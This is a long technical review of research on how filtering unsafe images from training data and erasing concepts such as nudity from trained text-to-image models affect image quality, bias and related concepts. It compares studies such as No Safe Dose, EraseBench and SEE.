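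OpenAI lists the new reductions for "man" and "woman", in that order, as 1 percent and −1 percent, and the old ones as 14 and 6 percent. This is a mix-up, because 14 percent was the earlier figure for "woman". The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* takes the new figures to be 1 percent for "woman" and −1 percent for "man", which would mean that "man" became slightly more common than in the unfiltered data. Whichever order is correct, the gap between the words shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. Reweighting helped with most of the words OpenAI checked, but not all.

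### What reweighting cannot restore

Reweighting can't bring back a pose that the filter removed completely, because no images of it remain to reweight. Choi and colleagues build this limit into their method by assuming that the biased dataset "shares the same support" as the reference dataset, meaning anything found in one can also occur in the other.

Reweighting also works badly when filtering has removed almost all the pictures of something. If only 10 of 1,000 pictures of a pose remain, giving each a weight of about 100 restores the pose's influence on training, but the model still trains on only ten bodies from ten angles. It might also memorise those ten pictures. OpenAI found that every training image its earlier models reproduced had many near-duplicates in the dataset, and a weight of 100 affects training in much the same way as 100 copies.

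Reweighting may only partly repair even a moderate loss. If the filter removes women in swimwear and keeps women in office clothes, a simple classifier will probably raise the weight of the office pictures, because they also show women. The model will then draw women more often, but it won't learn any more about knees and shoulders. OpenAI's caption counts can't show this problem, because the word "woman" counts the same whether the picture shows swimwear or office clothes.

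The weights may also be wrong. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) points out that errors in fixed weights carry over into a diffusion model's training. It proposes varying the weights with the amount of noise added to the image, which reduces the error in estimating them.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI relied less on broad filters and more on narrow ones. It writes that it "lowered the threshold" on the broad filters, which must mean that it loosened them, because it adds that the change gave it more training data. With LAION's classifier, lowering the threshold would make the filtering stricter.

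According to OpenAI, the looser filters also reduced the model's bias against generating women, who had been overrepresented among the images removed as sexual. Loosening the filters is a more direct remedy than reweighting because it returns some of the removed images to the training data. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't describe a version of DALL·E 3 trained with the old filters, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

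The finished DALL·E 3 system doesn't settle the question either. By default, it tended to draw people who looked white, young and female. That doesn't contradict the earlier result for CEOs, because a model can draw too many women overall and still draw executives as men. ChatGPT also rewrites vague prompts before DALL·E 3 receives them, and OpenAI tuned this rewriting to specify more diverse people. A picture of a female CEO may therefore result from the rewritten prompt rather than the training data.

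The looser filters may be why an early version of DALL·E 3 could still draw sexual content and sometimes produced suggestive pictures for innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park. The problem was most noticeable in pictures of women. OpenAI responded with a classifier that checks the finished pictures. When it flags one, the system redraws it while steering away from whatever the classifier rates as racy. In the released version, 0.7 percent of a set of prompts designed to provoke such pictures still produced them.

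OpenAI doesn't say whether the old filters would have prevented the suggestive pictures. If they would have, the company gave up some of the model's safety for better coverage of women, then relied on later checks to compensate.

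## Controlled training experiments

OpenAI trained two matched versions of GLIDE but published almost no figures from them. Three later studies trained image generators from scratch, with and without certain images, and reported the results in much more detail. None reports a test of anatomy, but they show when filtering is likely to hurt harmless abilities.

### Seven datasets with different shares of unsafe images

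Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model design separately on seven datasets. They started with 7.94 million images generated with FLUX and Midjourney, taken from three public collections. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks images for unsafe content, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 percent. The researchers removed the flagged images to make one dataset, and duplicated them to make two others in which 5 and 9.6 percent of the images were unsafe. They also made three smaller datasets to separate the effect of the number of unsafe images from the effect of their share. Every training run used the same text encoder, random seed and number of steps (100,000).

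Each finished model then drew a picture for each of 10,000 test prompts. A thousand of the prompts were harmless, and the other 9,000 were meant to produce unsafe pictures in nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons. Each model also drew another 30,000 pictures from ordinary MSCOCO captions, which were scored for quality using FID (lower is better), CLIPScore and ImageReward (higher is better for both).

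| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 26.3 | 0.260 | −1.215 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 26.8 | 0.261 | −1.208 |
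| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.5 | 0.256 | −1.209 |

Models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe images, but only on unsafe prompts. On harmless prompts, about 1 percent of every model's images were unsafe. The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 percent unsafe outputs when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2 percent when mixed into 1 million.

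A model trained for a fixed number of steps also sees each unsafe image more often if the dataset is smaller, which could explain the difference. The researchers checked this by training another model for twice as long on data with 0.6 percent unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, whereas doubling the share of unsafe images in the data to 1.2 percent raised it by 1.6 percentage points.

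The researchers summarised the results for all seven models with a curve:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 \times \frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

Here $p$ is the percentage of unsafe training images and $q$ is the percentage of unsafe outputs. The fraction reaches one half when $p$ is 1.2, so on this curve the first 1.2 percent of unsafe images raises $q$ at least as much as any amount added after it. The curve is a rough summary because it has four fitted parameters and is based on only seven models, but the measured rates follow the same pattern. Reducing the unsafe share of training images from 9.6 to 5 percent lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by less than one percentage point, while reducing it from 1.2 percent to zero lowered the rate by 4 points.

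Developers therefore benefit most from removing the last few unsafe images. But these are also the hardest to remove without a strict cut-off, which discards most of the dataset's harmless images.

### The unsafe pictures that remained

The model trained without any flagged images still drew unsafe pictures for 16.6 percent of the prompts. Friedrich and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, blamed the frozen text encoder, which had learned about unsafe subjects from its own training data. The encoder does affect the results. The rate was 9.6 percent with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to forget unsafe content, and 14.7 percent with ordinary CLIP.

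For the later version, the researchers looked for a direction in the encoder's output that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removed it. This didn't reduce the unsafe rate, which was 15.6 percent on 256 prompts before the removal and 16.8 percent after. They now think the denoising network assembles unsafe pictures from parts it learned in harmless ones. A network three times as large gave almost the same results, with 16.3 percent unsafe outputs with filtering and 19.7 percent without it.

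Further training also undid much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images, none of them unsafe according to four classifiers. The share of unsafe outputs from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, probably because the model got better at drawing in general, including at drawing unsafe images.

### How far the quality result reaches

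The quality scores show no measurable cost from filtering. The filtered model did have the worst FID and the worst ImageReward of the seven, but by tiny margins and with no trend across the other models. In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues called filtering "effectively free". The later version drops that phrase and claims no measurable cost in the three named scores, which is a fairer description of the evidence. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which filters its own training data and supplied some of the computing power.)

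The scores were unlikely to show a small loss from removing 1.2 percent of the images. When the researchers removed almost 99 percent, FID improved and the other two scores hardly changed.

Most of that 1.2 percent was flagged for something other than nudity or sexual content. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent of the flagged images, nudity 27.9 percent and sexual content 13.7 percent. The filter therefore removed about 40,000 nude or sexual images, or one in every 200 images in the dataset. Stability AI's filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 probably removed a far larger share.

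The filtered model could also still draw nudes. LlavaGuard found nudity in 2.7 percent of the filtered model's test pictures, compared with 4.5 percent for the model trained on the original data. The filter may have missed some nudes, or the model may have learned to draw bare bodies from pictures of swimwear and sports. Either way, we can't tell from this result what happens to a model that has learned nothing about nudity.

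A bigger problem for studying anatomy is that other image generators made all the training pictures. FLUX.1-dev gets human anatomy wrong in more than half of its pictures on MagicBench. Both the filtered and the unfiltered model learned from bodies of roughly this quality, so neither was likely to learn good anatomy. Black Forest Labs says it now removes nudes from its training data. If it also did this for FLUX, even the "unfiltered" model learned largely from the output of filtered models.

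The trained models were also weak. Their ImageReward scores were around −1.2, while Li and colleagues measured 1.04 for FLUX.1-dev. The prompts differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Filtering might do more visible damage to a better model, because a model that already draws most handstands badly has little ability to lose.

### Four judges and a stricter filter

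The classifier that checked the training images could have missed unsafe ones, so Friedrich and colleagues ran three more on the same images: ShieldGemma, LlamaGuard 3 and Stable Diffusion's output checker. They also ran all four classifiers on 1.5 million real photographs from the MONET collection. The table compares how much each classifier flagged, and its last column covers the pictures the filtered model drew for the 10,000 test prompts.

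| Classifier | AI-generated training images | Real photographs | Filtered model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 1.07% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 2.43% | 1.18% | 9.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12.76% | 3.38% | 9.2% |

LlamaGuard 3 flagged ten times as many training images as LlavaGuard did, but only about half as many of the filtered model's pictures, so it can't simply be a stricter version of LlavaGuard. The four classifiers define "unsafe" differently, and switching between them changes which harmless images the model loses as well as how many.

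All four classifiers flagged fewer pictures as unsafe from the filtered model than from the model trained on the original data, so the main safety result is unlikely to be a quirk of LlavaGuard. The exact percentages are less reliable. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged about a third of the pictures from both models, and the rates fell as training continued. Those early pictures were presumably crude, so LlavaGuard may sometimes misclassify deformed bodies as injured or naked.

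For the strictest dataset, the researchers kept an image only if all four classifiers classified it as safe. This removed 14.7 percent of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. Of the removed images, 93 percent were flagged by only one classifier, usually LlamaGuard 3, so many of them were probably harmless by most people's standards. Unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. Part of that drop could be chance, since five copies of the filtered model had differed by almost five percentage points in an earlier test.

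The strictly filtered model would have been the most informative for studying collateral loss. Its filter removed about the same share of images as LAION's classifier would at the cut-off used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, judging by the 14.4 percent that DataComp measured on random web images. But the paper reports only this model's unsafe rate, not its FID, CLIPScore or ImageReward, and doesn't describe what the discarded images showed. The claim that filtering doesn't reduce quality is therefore based only on results from the mild filter.

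The same gap affects the one model trained on real photographs, which drew unsafe pictures for 23.1 percent of the prompts. The paper has no quality scores for it, and Friedrich and colleagues didn't train a second model on the same photographs without the filter. MONET's makers had also removed NSFW images before the researchers got the data, so even without their filter it would have contained few nudes.

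### Removing images of children

Creţu and colleagues tested how a model is affected by a filter that removes far more. The filter keeps images of children out of datasets that also contain adult sexual content, as child-safety groups recommend. Creţu and colleagues concluded that it offers only limited protection, and Koltermann (2026) summarises the study the same way for the German research centre CISPA in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

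The researchers first needed a way to find pictures of children. They compared more than 20 methods, including estimating ages from faces, searching captions for certain words, and using a vision-language model. They tested these methods on two sets of hand-labelled pictures. One had about 10,000 captioned pictures of people from CC3M, a web collection with fairly clean captions, and the other had about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web images with visible faces.

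The method that detected the most children in CC3M combined LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with a list of 556 words and phrases for children. It detected 93.9 percent of the children but also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without any. The word list caused most of these mistakes because the program matched its terms even inside other words in the captions, such as "brat" in "celebration".

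LLaVA on its own, given the picture and caption, found 89.8 percent of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the rest. In this test set, adding the word list caught about 70 more pictures of children but also removed about 1,800 more pictures of adults, or roughly 26 for each extra picture of a child. The researchers still chose the combined method because they wanted to miss as few children as possible.

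The filter removed 27.2 percent of CC3M and 26.7 percent of LAION-Face. The researchers estimate that only about 7 percent of CC3M shows children, so around three-quarters of the images removed from it were false positives, compared with about 60 percent for LAION-Face. The filter therefore removed images of children, the things that tend to appear with them, and many unrelated pictures from the models' training data.

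### Small changes in the average, large ones in "playground"

For each collection, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion's denoising network from scratch, separately on the filtered and unfiltered data. They kept the starting weights, image order and added noise the same as far as possible. They then calculated CMMD for two sets of test images from MSCOCO and two from CC3M. One set from each source contained only images with faces.

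Removing more than a quarter of the data hardly changed this score. Of the eight comparisons, only two showed a statistically significant change, both for the CC3M model on CC3M's own pictures. CMMD rose from 1.183 to 1.221 on the general set and from 1.395 to 1.466 on pictures with faces, so the filtered model did slightly worse. The model also did worse on faces than on general pictures for MSCOCO, though that difference could be chance. For LAION-Face, three of the four scores improved very slightly after filtering.

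The researchers then tested three subjects that often appear with children. They had each model draw 50 pictures for each of the one-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman". At least three people rated each picture without knowing what the study was about. For "playground", they rated their confidence that the picture showed a playground from −3 to 3. For "mother" and "woman", they rated whether the picture showed an adult woman, estimated her age, and noted whether it looked like a photograph or something more stylised, such as a painting or a doll.

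The researchers also trained a second pair of filtered models using detectors with fewer false positives. For LAION-Face, the second detector wrongly flagged 7.8 percent of the test pictures without children, compared with 18.1 percent for the first, and found almost as many children. The table shows how each filtered model differed from the unfiltered one. For style, a figure of 2 means the odds of a stylised picture doubled. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

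| Prompt and rating | CC3M, first filter | CC3M, fewer false positives | LAION-Face, first filter | LAION-Face, fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Playground": is it one? | (−0.35) | −0.92 | −2.28 | −1.78 |
| "Mother": an adult woman? | +1.01 | +0.82 | (+0.30) | +0.63 |
| "Mother": age in years | +12.5 | +13.6 | +8.8 | (+2.9) |
| "Mother": odds of stylised picture | (2.4) | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
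| "Woman": an adult woman? | (−0.15) | (−0.37) | (−0.24) | (+0.01) |
| "Woman": age in years | (−6.3) | (−4.2) | (+2.8) | (−0.7) |
| "Woman": odds of stylised picture | (0.9) | (0.9) | 2.2 | (0.6) |

The largest loss was for playgrounds in LAION-Face. Adjusted for how good the pictures looked, the average rating fell from about 1.3 to about −1, so raters went from mostly seeing a playground to mostly not seeing one. The researchers' explanation is convincing. Every LAION-Face image contains a face, and the faces at a playground usually belong to children, so the filter would have removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's images have no people in them, so the CC3M model still had empty playgrounds to learn from.

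Filtering changed the results for "mother" in a different way. If anything, the filtered models were better at drawing an adult woman for this prompt, probably because fewer of the training pictures of mothers included a child. But the women looked 9 to 13 years older under the first filter. That filter removes photographs of mothers with small children, and those mothers tend to be young. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't measure this.

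The paper's tables support the introduction's claim that filtering made it harder to get young women for "mother", but not the same claim for "woman". None of the four filtered models drew significantly older women for "woman", and the only significant change for that prompt was a more stylised look from one LAION-Face model.

### What a more precise filter repaired and damaged

The second filter reduced the damage for LAION-Face. The age gap for "mother" shrank from 8.8 years to a statistically insignificant 2.9, and "woman" no longer led to more stylised pictures. The first filter had probably removed many young adults by mistake. Playgrounds remained almost as hard to draw, which suggests that false positives did not cause all the damage. This would be expected if most of the lost playground pictures did contain children.

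For CC3M, the second filter caused a significant loss in the model's ability to draw playgrounds, which the first had not, and made pictures of mothers more stylised. The age gap for "mother" stayed about the same. The loss of playgrounds seems odd, because the second filter removed fewer harmless images than the first.

A possible reason is that the second CC3M filter replaced the word list with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that read each caption and judged whether it pointed to a child. A caption such as "a playground in the park" contains no word for a child, so the word list would not flag it. A language model could guess that the playground has children in it and remove the picture. If so, the second filter made fewer mistakes overall, but they were concentrated on one harmless subject. The researchers don't test this explanation, and chance differences between training runs could also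 be responsible.

The study trained only one copy of each filtered model, so any of the changes could partly reflect chance in training. The significance tests account only for chance variation in the 50 pictures and their ratings. Still, 13 of the 28 changes in the table are significant, and only one or two would be expected if filtering had no effect and the tests worked as intended. The loss of playgrounds in LAION-Face is also much too large to attribute to an unlucky training run without good reason.

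A more serious limitation is the choice of subjects. The researchers picked all three because they expected children to appear with them, and didn't test subjects less associated with children, such as bicycles or harbours, in the same way. The small changes in CMMD suggest that the models had not become much worse overall, but CMMD barely changed even when the models lost the ability to draw playgrounds, so it can't establish that they could still draw bicycles well.

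Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to reduce the trouble with playgrounds, because more pictures of them would pass the filter, but they don't expect it to correct the skew in mothers' ages. If a filter removes a larger share of young mothers than of older ones, the remaining pictures will be skewed toward older mothers however many there are.

### Removing 38 percent of the data

In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a clear drop even in average scores. They trained one model on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images, and another of the same design on CC12M with everything in 11 categories removed. They chose six categories as unsafe, covering weapons, copyrighted characters and artworks, and children. The other five were harmless and served as an extra test. All 11 together made up about 38 percent of the data.

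The researchers tested both models only on prompts that didn't involve the removed categories. On DPG-Bench, which checks whether a picture matches a long, detailed prompt, the unfiltered model scored 84.21 and the filtered model scored 79.30. On PRISM-Bench, a broader quality test, the scores were 5.59 and 4.79. In the published examples, the filtered model had trouble with counting, matching colours to objects, and imaginative scenes.

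In an experiment with ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, researchers kept 131 categories, nearly all of them dogs or their relatives, and removed the other 869. A model trained only on the kept categories could still draw the right breed, but its pictures fit the whole prompt less well. In one of the two designs tested, breed accuracy fell only from 83 to 79 percent, while VQAScore, which measures this fit, fell from 0.79 to 0.63.

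Another test used prompts for dogs made of materials such as bronze, moss and algae, which rarely appear in photographs of real dogs. A program compared each picture with a reference made by a much stronger generator. The average similarity was 0.77 for the model trained on everything and 0.69 for the one trained on dogs. The second model had learned what a chihuahua looks like, but its training images contained hardly any bronze.

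Rajan and colleagues show that what a model learns from unsafe images can help it draw safe subjects. The claim that a model needs nudes to draw clothed people well depends on the same kind of transfer. They trained a model that learns from unsafe images but keeps the unsafe subjects in a separate part of the network, which the developer removes before release. On DPG-Bench, this model recovered about 60 percent of the performance lost to filtering. In a toy version with handwritten digits, the model learned thick strokes from the "unsafe" digits 5 to 9 and used them to draw a thick 4, although every 4 in its training data was thin.

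The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers were proposing an alternative to filtering, so they had a reason to look for conditions where filtering does badly. They didn't train a model on a random 62 percent of CC12M, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from having less data. And the paper's list of removed categories doesn't include nudity, so the study can't show whether a model learns anything from images of nudes that it doesn't learn from images of clothed people.

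### Why the results differ

The findings of Friedrich et al. and Creţu et al. are broadly compatible. Both found that filtering had little effect on average scores, but averages can hide a loss of ability to draw particular subjects, and only Creţu et al. also examined those. Nobody has checked whether the filtered model in *No Safe Dose* became worse at drawing any particular subjects.

The model trained without unsafe images probably lost less of its ability to draw other subjects than the models trained without images of children. Its filter removed 1.2 percent of the data, while the child filters removed more than a quarter. The unsafe images were also spread over nine unrelated categories, from weapons to animal cruelty. Few everyday subjects seem to appear mainly in such images, the way playgrounds appear mainly in images with children. Protest marches with guns might be an exception,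 judging by OpenAI's experience with GLIDE.

The choice of score explains part of the gap between the child-filtering study and *Pristine Models*. CMMD, like FID, ignores the prompts, so unlike DPG-Bench it doesn't penalise a model for drawing a park instead of the playground in the prompt.

The kind of images removed seems to matter as well as the number. Friedrich and colleagues discarded almost 99 percent of their images at random, and FID and CLIPScore barely changed. Rajan and colleagues removed about 87 percent of ImageNet's categories, and FID got clearly worse even on dogs, from 6.7 to 8.2. Removing images by subject can eliminate every picture of bronze, for example, while random removal leaves some images of each subject. The two studies used different data and models, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that removing a quarter of its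 images as near-duplicates did no harm.

### The missing experiment on anatomy

None of this settles the complaint about Stable Diffusion 2.0. Settling it would require an experiment that trains four versions of the same model on real web photographs, with illegal material removed from the training data for all four.

| Model | Removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Nothing further |
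| Explicit images removed | Images that people have confirmed are explicit |
| Broad filter | Everything that LAION's classifier scores above 0.1 |
| Random removal | As many images as the broad filter removes, chosen at random |

If the model trained without explicit images drew clothed people worse than the unfiltered model, nudes would be useful for learning anatomy. If only the broad filter made these drawings worse, its false positives would be the cause, and a better classifier could fix the problem. Removing images at random would control for the smaller training set.

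The researchers should have people judge specific poses and also count how many pictures of each pose the filters removed. None of the three studies counted the removed pictures for the subjects it tested.

The confirmed-explicit dataset would take the most human work. The broad filter might flag about 216,000 of the 1.5 million photographs, based on the 14.4 percent rate in DataComp. Checking them at five seconds each would take one person about 300 hours. Training five copies of each model would take roughly 2,400 GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as the average main run in *No Safe Dose*. That is less than half of that study's total. The bigger risk is that such a small model would draw handstands badly even without a filter, so the researchers should check this before training the other versions.

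A smaller test is possible now, because Friedrich and colleagues have released their trained models to other researchers. Two of these were trained on 769,000 images each, one using only images that all four classifiers passed and the other a random selection of images that LlavaGuard passed. Since the datasets are the same size, any difference in how the models draw bodies would come from which images the strict filter removed, or from luck in training. Based on the study's computing figures, generating 10,000 images would take less than two GPU-hours. Finding no difference would prove little, because both models learned from flawed bodies drawn by other generators. But if the strictly filtered model drew bodies clearly worse, that would be a reason to doubt that strict filtering is harmless, and to run the full experiment.

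## Tests of erasing concepts from finished models

Erasure is much easier to study than filtering. A researcher can erase a concept from a downloaded model, often within minutes, and then run the original and the edited copy on the same prompts and seeds. The two models differ only in the edit, so every test is a matched comparison, which is rare in studies of filtering.

### Training the network to steer away

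Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only the name of the concept, such as "nudity", and two copies of the model. One copy stays fixed while the other learns. In each step, the learning copy starts drawing a picture for the word and stops partway, while the picture is still noisy. The fixed copy then estimates the noise twice, with the word and with a blank prompt. The difference between the two estimates represents what the word contributes. Training pushes the learning copy's estimate for the word towards

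$$\epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)]$$

where $\epsilon^*$ is the fixed copy's estimate, $x_t$ the half-drawn picture, $c$ the word and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. This is classifier-free guidance in reverse. If one number in the estimate is 0.2 with a blank prompt and 0.5 with "nudity", the target is −0.1 at a strength of 1 and −2.8 at a strength of 10.

ESD's training target does not protect other concepts. The method limits damage to them through short training (1,000 steps of one picture each), a moderate erasure strength and the choice of layers to change. For nudity, it uses the broader edit, which changes everything except the cross-attention layers.

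Gandikota and colleagues tested this broad version by erasing ten easily recognised objects, one at a time, and having an image classifier check 500 pictures of each object. Before erasure, the classifier recognised the objects in 78.2 percent of pictures on average. Erasing an object reduced its own recognition rate to an average of 12.6 percent and that of the other nine to 63.2 percent. Erasing "French horn" reduced the rate for the other nine to 49.4 percent. The ten objects include a church, a fish and a garbage truck, so the damage extended to things that look unlike the erased object.

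They also erased nudity at three strengths and tested the same ten objects.

| Strength ($\eta$) | Nudity removed | Drop in recognition of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Removing the last few nudes damages a model's ability to draw other things far more than removing most of them does. At the lowest erasure strength, the model became worse at drawing chainsaws and golf balls, but its FID on 30,000 ordinary captions improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68.

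*Obliviate* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in three newer models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. Stronger guidance away from a concept generally erased more of it but worsened FID, especially in one of the models, EMU3-Gen.

### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skip the training and calculate the new weights directly. Each cross-attention layer has two matrices that process the encoded prompt. One produces keys, which help decide where in the picture a word matters, and the other produces values, which carry what the word adds there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

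$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

Here $E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $P$ the list to preserve, and $c$ the encoded text of a concept. The target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a harmless substitute. For nudity the substitute is a blank prompt, and for a painter it can be the word "art". The problem has an exact solution, which a computer finds in less than a minute:

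$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Unlike ESD, UCE uses an explicit list of concepts to preserve. But a single matrix handles every word, so changing its output for one concept also shifts its output for concepts with similar encodings, and no list can include them all.

UCE did much better than ESD on nearly the same test of ten objects. Recognition of the erased object fell to 2.6 percent, while recognition of the others rose slightly, to 79.8 percent, even without a list of objects to preserve. But UCE reduced the number of pictures with nudity by only 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD in the same test.

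UCE also has a limit on how much it can erase at once. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the list to preserve. Erasing 100 left FID on ordinary captions almost unchanged, at 15.1 compared with 14.5 for the original model. Erasing 500 raised it to 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their captions well. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of artists to draw properly. It is also possible that 500 edits to the same few matrices badly damage them.

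*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, but notes that direct edits like UCE's vary in how well they preserve unrelated features.

### Similar, paired and related concepts

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), from a mostly Google team, has the largest set of tests of how erasing a concept affects closely related ones. Its benchmark, EraseBench, covers more than 100 concepts. The team erased a concept from Stable Diffusion and then prompted the model for related ones, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt. They asked for tigers after erasing "cat", Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh, and the moon after erasing "sun". They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested concept.

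Besides ESD and UCE, the tests covered three other methods. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept and merges them into the model. Receler and AdvUnlearn train against prompts designed to bring the concept back. In the table, lower figures are better in the first column and worse in the others.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
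| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Artists' styles were damaged most, which makes sense because styles overlap more than animals do. Erasing a concept also harmed others in the same category. After the researchers erased eight concepts, including "goldfish", accuracy on relatives such as the guppy fell from 92.1 percent to 66.9 percent with MACE and to 36.7 percent with Receler.

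UCE seems to do almost no harm here, but it left the erased object recognisable in two-fifths of the pictures. Its advantage shrank when Amara and colleagues had a vision-language model answer questions about each picture. On prompts for similar objects, the original model scored 89.0 percent for including the requested object, compared with 83.1 percent for AdvUnlearn, 80.3 percent for UCE and 67.1 percent for MACE.

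Recognisable pictures could also be badly drawn. A program trained on people's ratings scored each picture for visible distortions, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. Erasing "cat" lowered the average score for related animals from 87.7 to between 72 and 75 with all three methods tested, and UCE scored lowest. The distortions included misplaced body parts. Eleven people from the researchers' own institution compared pairs of pictures and also preferred those from the original model.

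Adding the cat's relatives, tigers and panthers, to the list of concepts to preserve helped the model draw them more faithfully, but distortions remained and the model gradually began drawing the erased cat again.

### Attributes on the wrong object

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested more specific prompts in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE, combines 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials to give 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They generated four pictures for each prompt. Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested concept about 92 percent of the time. After erasure with each of six methods, accuracy on the concepts the model was supposed to keep fell to between 53 and 67 percent, and UCE again scored highest.

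Concepts close to the erased one lost more. For example, erasing "blue couch" made the models unable to draw a blue chair. UCE lost 25 points here and only 2 on EraseBench's similar objects, possibly because many SEE prompts share a colour or material with the erased concept. An edit that weakens "blue couch" may also weaken "blue".

One of the benchmark's tests uses prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the erased one, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The original model wrongly applied the attribute to the other object in 35 percent of pictures. After erasure, the rate rose to between 52 and 61 percent. In one example, the bench disappeared and the model drew a wooden bird. The word "wooden" still affects the picture even though the model no longer draws the bench it describes. Users will see this side effect only if they ask for the erased object.

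### Unrelated concepts

EraseBench focuses on concepts related to the erased one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) also tested concepts with no obvious connection to it. They erased ten objects and three art styles one at a time, and after each erasure they used the model to generate ten pictures of each of the other twelve concepts.

| Method | Accuracy on the other concepts |
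|---|---|
| UCE | 75.0% |
| RECE | 71.7% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 71.3% |
| ESD, all other layers | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2% |

Lu and colleagues do not give a comparable score for the unedited model, but nine of their ten objects also appear in the original test of ESD, where Stable Diffusion scored 78.2 percent. UCE therefore probably lowered the score by only a few points, and gradient ascent by about 25.

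Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, raising the model's error on pictures of the concept. Lu and colleagues distinguish such methods, which damage the model's knowledge of the concept, from methods like UCE, which mostly stop the prompt from leading to it. Methods that damage the knowledge are harder to get around, but they also do more harm to the model's ability to draw other things.

How harmful a method looks also depends partly on the settings the tester chooses. The broad version of ESD scored 70.4 percent here and 63.2 percent in its inventors' own test, where they trained it for five times as many steps but at half the learning rate.

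### People and bodies after nudity erasure

These benchmarks mostly test objects, animals and artists' styles, and provide little evidence about anatomy. SEE leaves out the category "person". EraseBench includes some explicit concepts, but its main results for them combine successful removal and side effects in one score.

In *Co-occurring Associated REtained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0. They erased "nudity" from models using AdvUnlearn, STEREO and a third method, AGE. When prompted with "a person", the edited models often failed to draw one. Kim and colleagues suspect that CLIP encodes "nudity" and "person" in overlapping ways because the two often occur together.

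They point out that FID and CLIPScore don't measure this kind of loss, so they built a score that does. CLIP compares each picture with the word "person" and with 80 unrelated object names, and the picture passes only if "person" fits best. The results tracked human counts closely across several methods and erased concepts, with a correlation of 0.905. The main disagreement was over STEREO, because people could find figures in its pictures that were often too degraded for CLIP to recognise. These degraded figures sound much like what users saw in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

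Kim and colleagues were promoting their own method, ReCARE, so they had a reason to look for tests that other methods fail. ReCARE collects words associated with pictures of the erased concept, discards those too close to the concept, and trains the model to keep the rest. For nudity, the discarded words include "body". ReCARE may therefore preserve a model's ability to include people in a picture better than its ability to draw their anatomy correctly.

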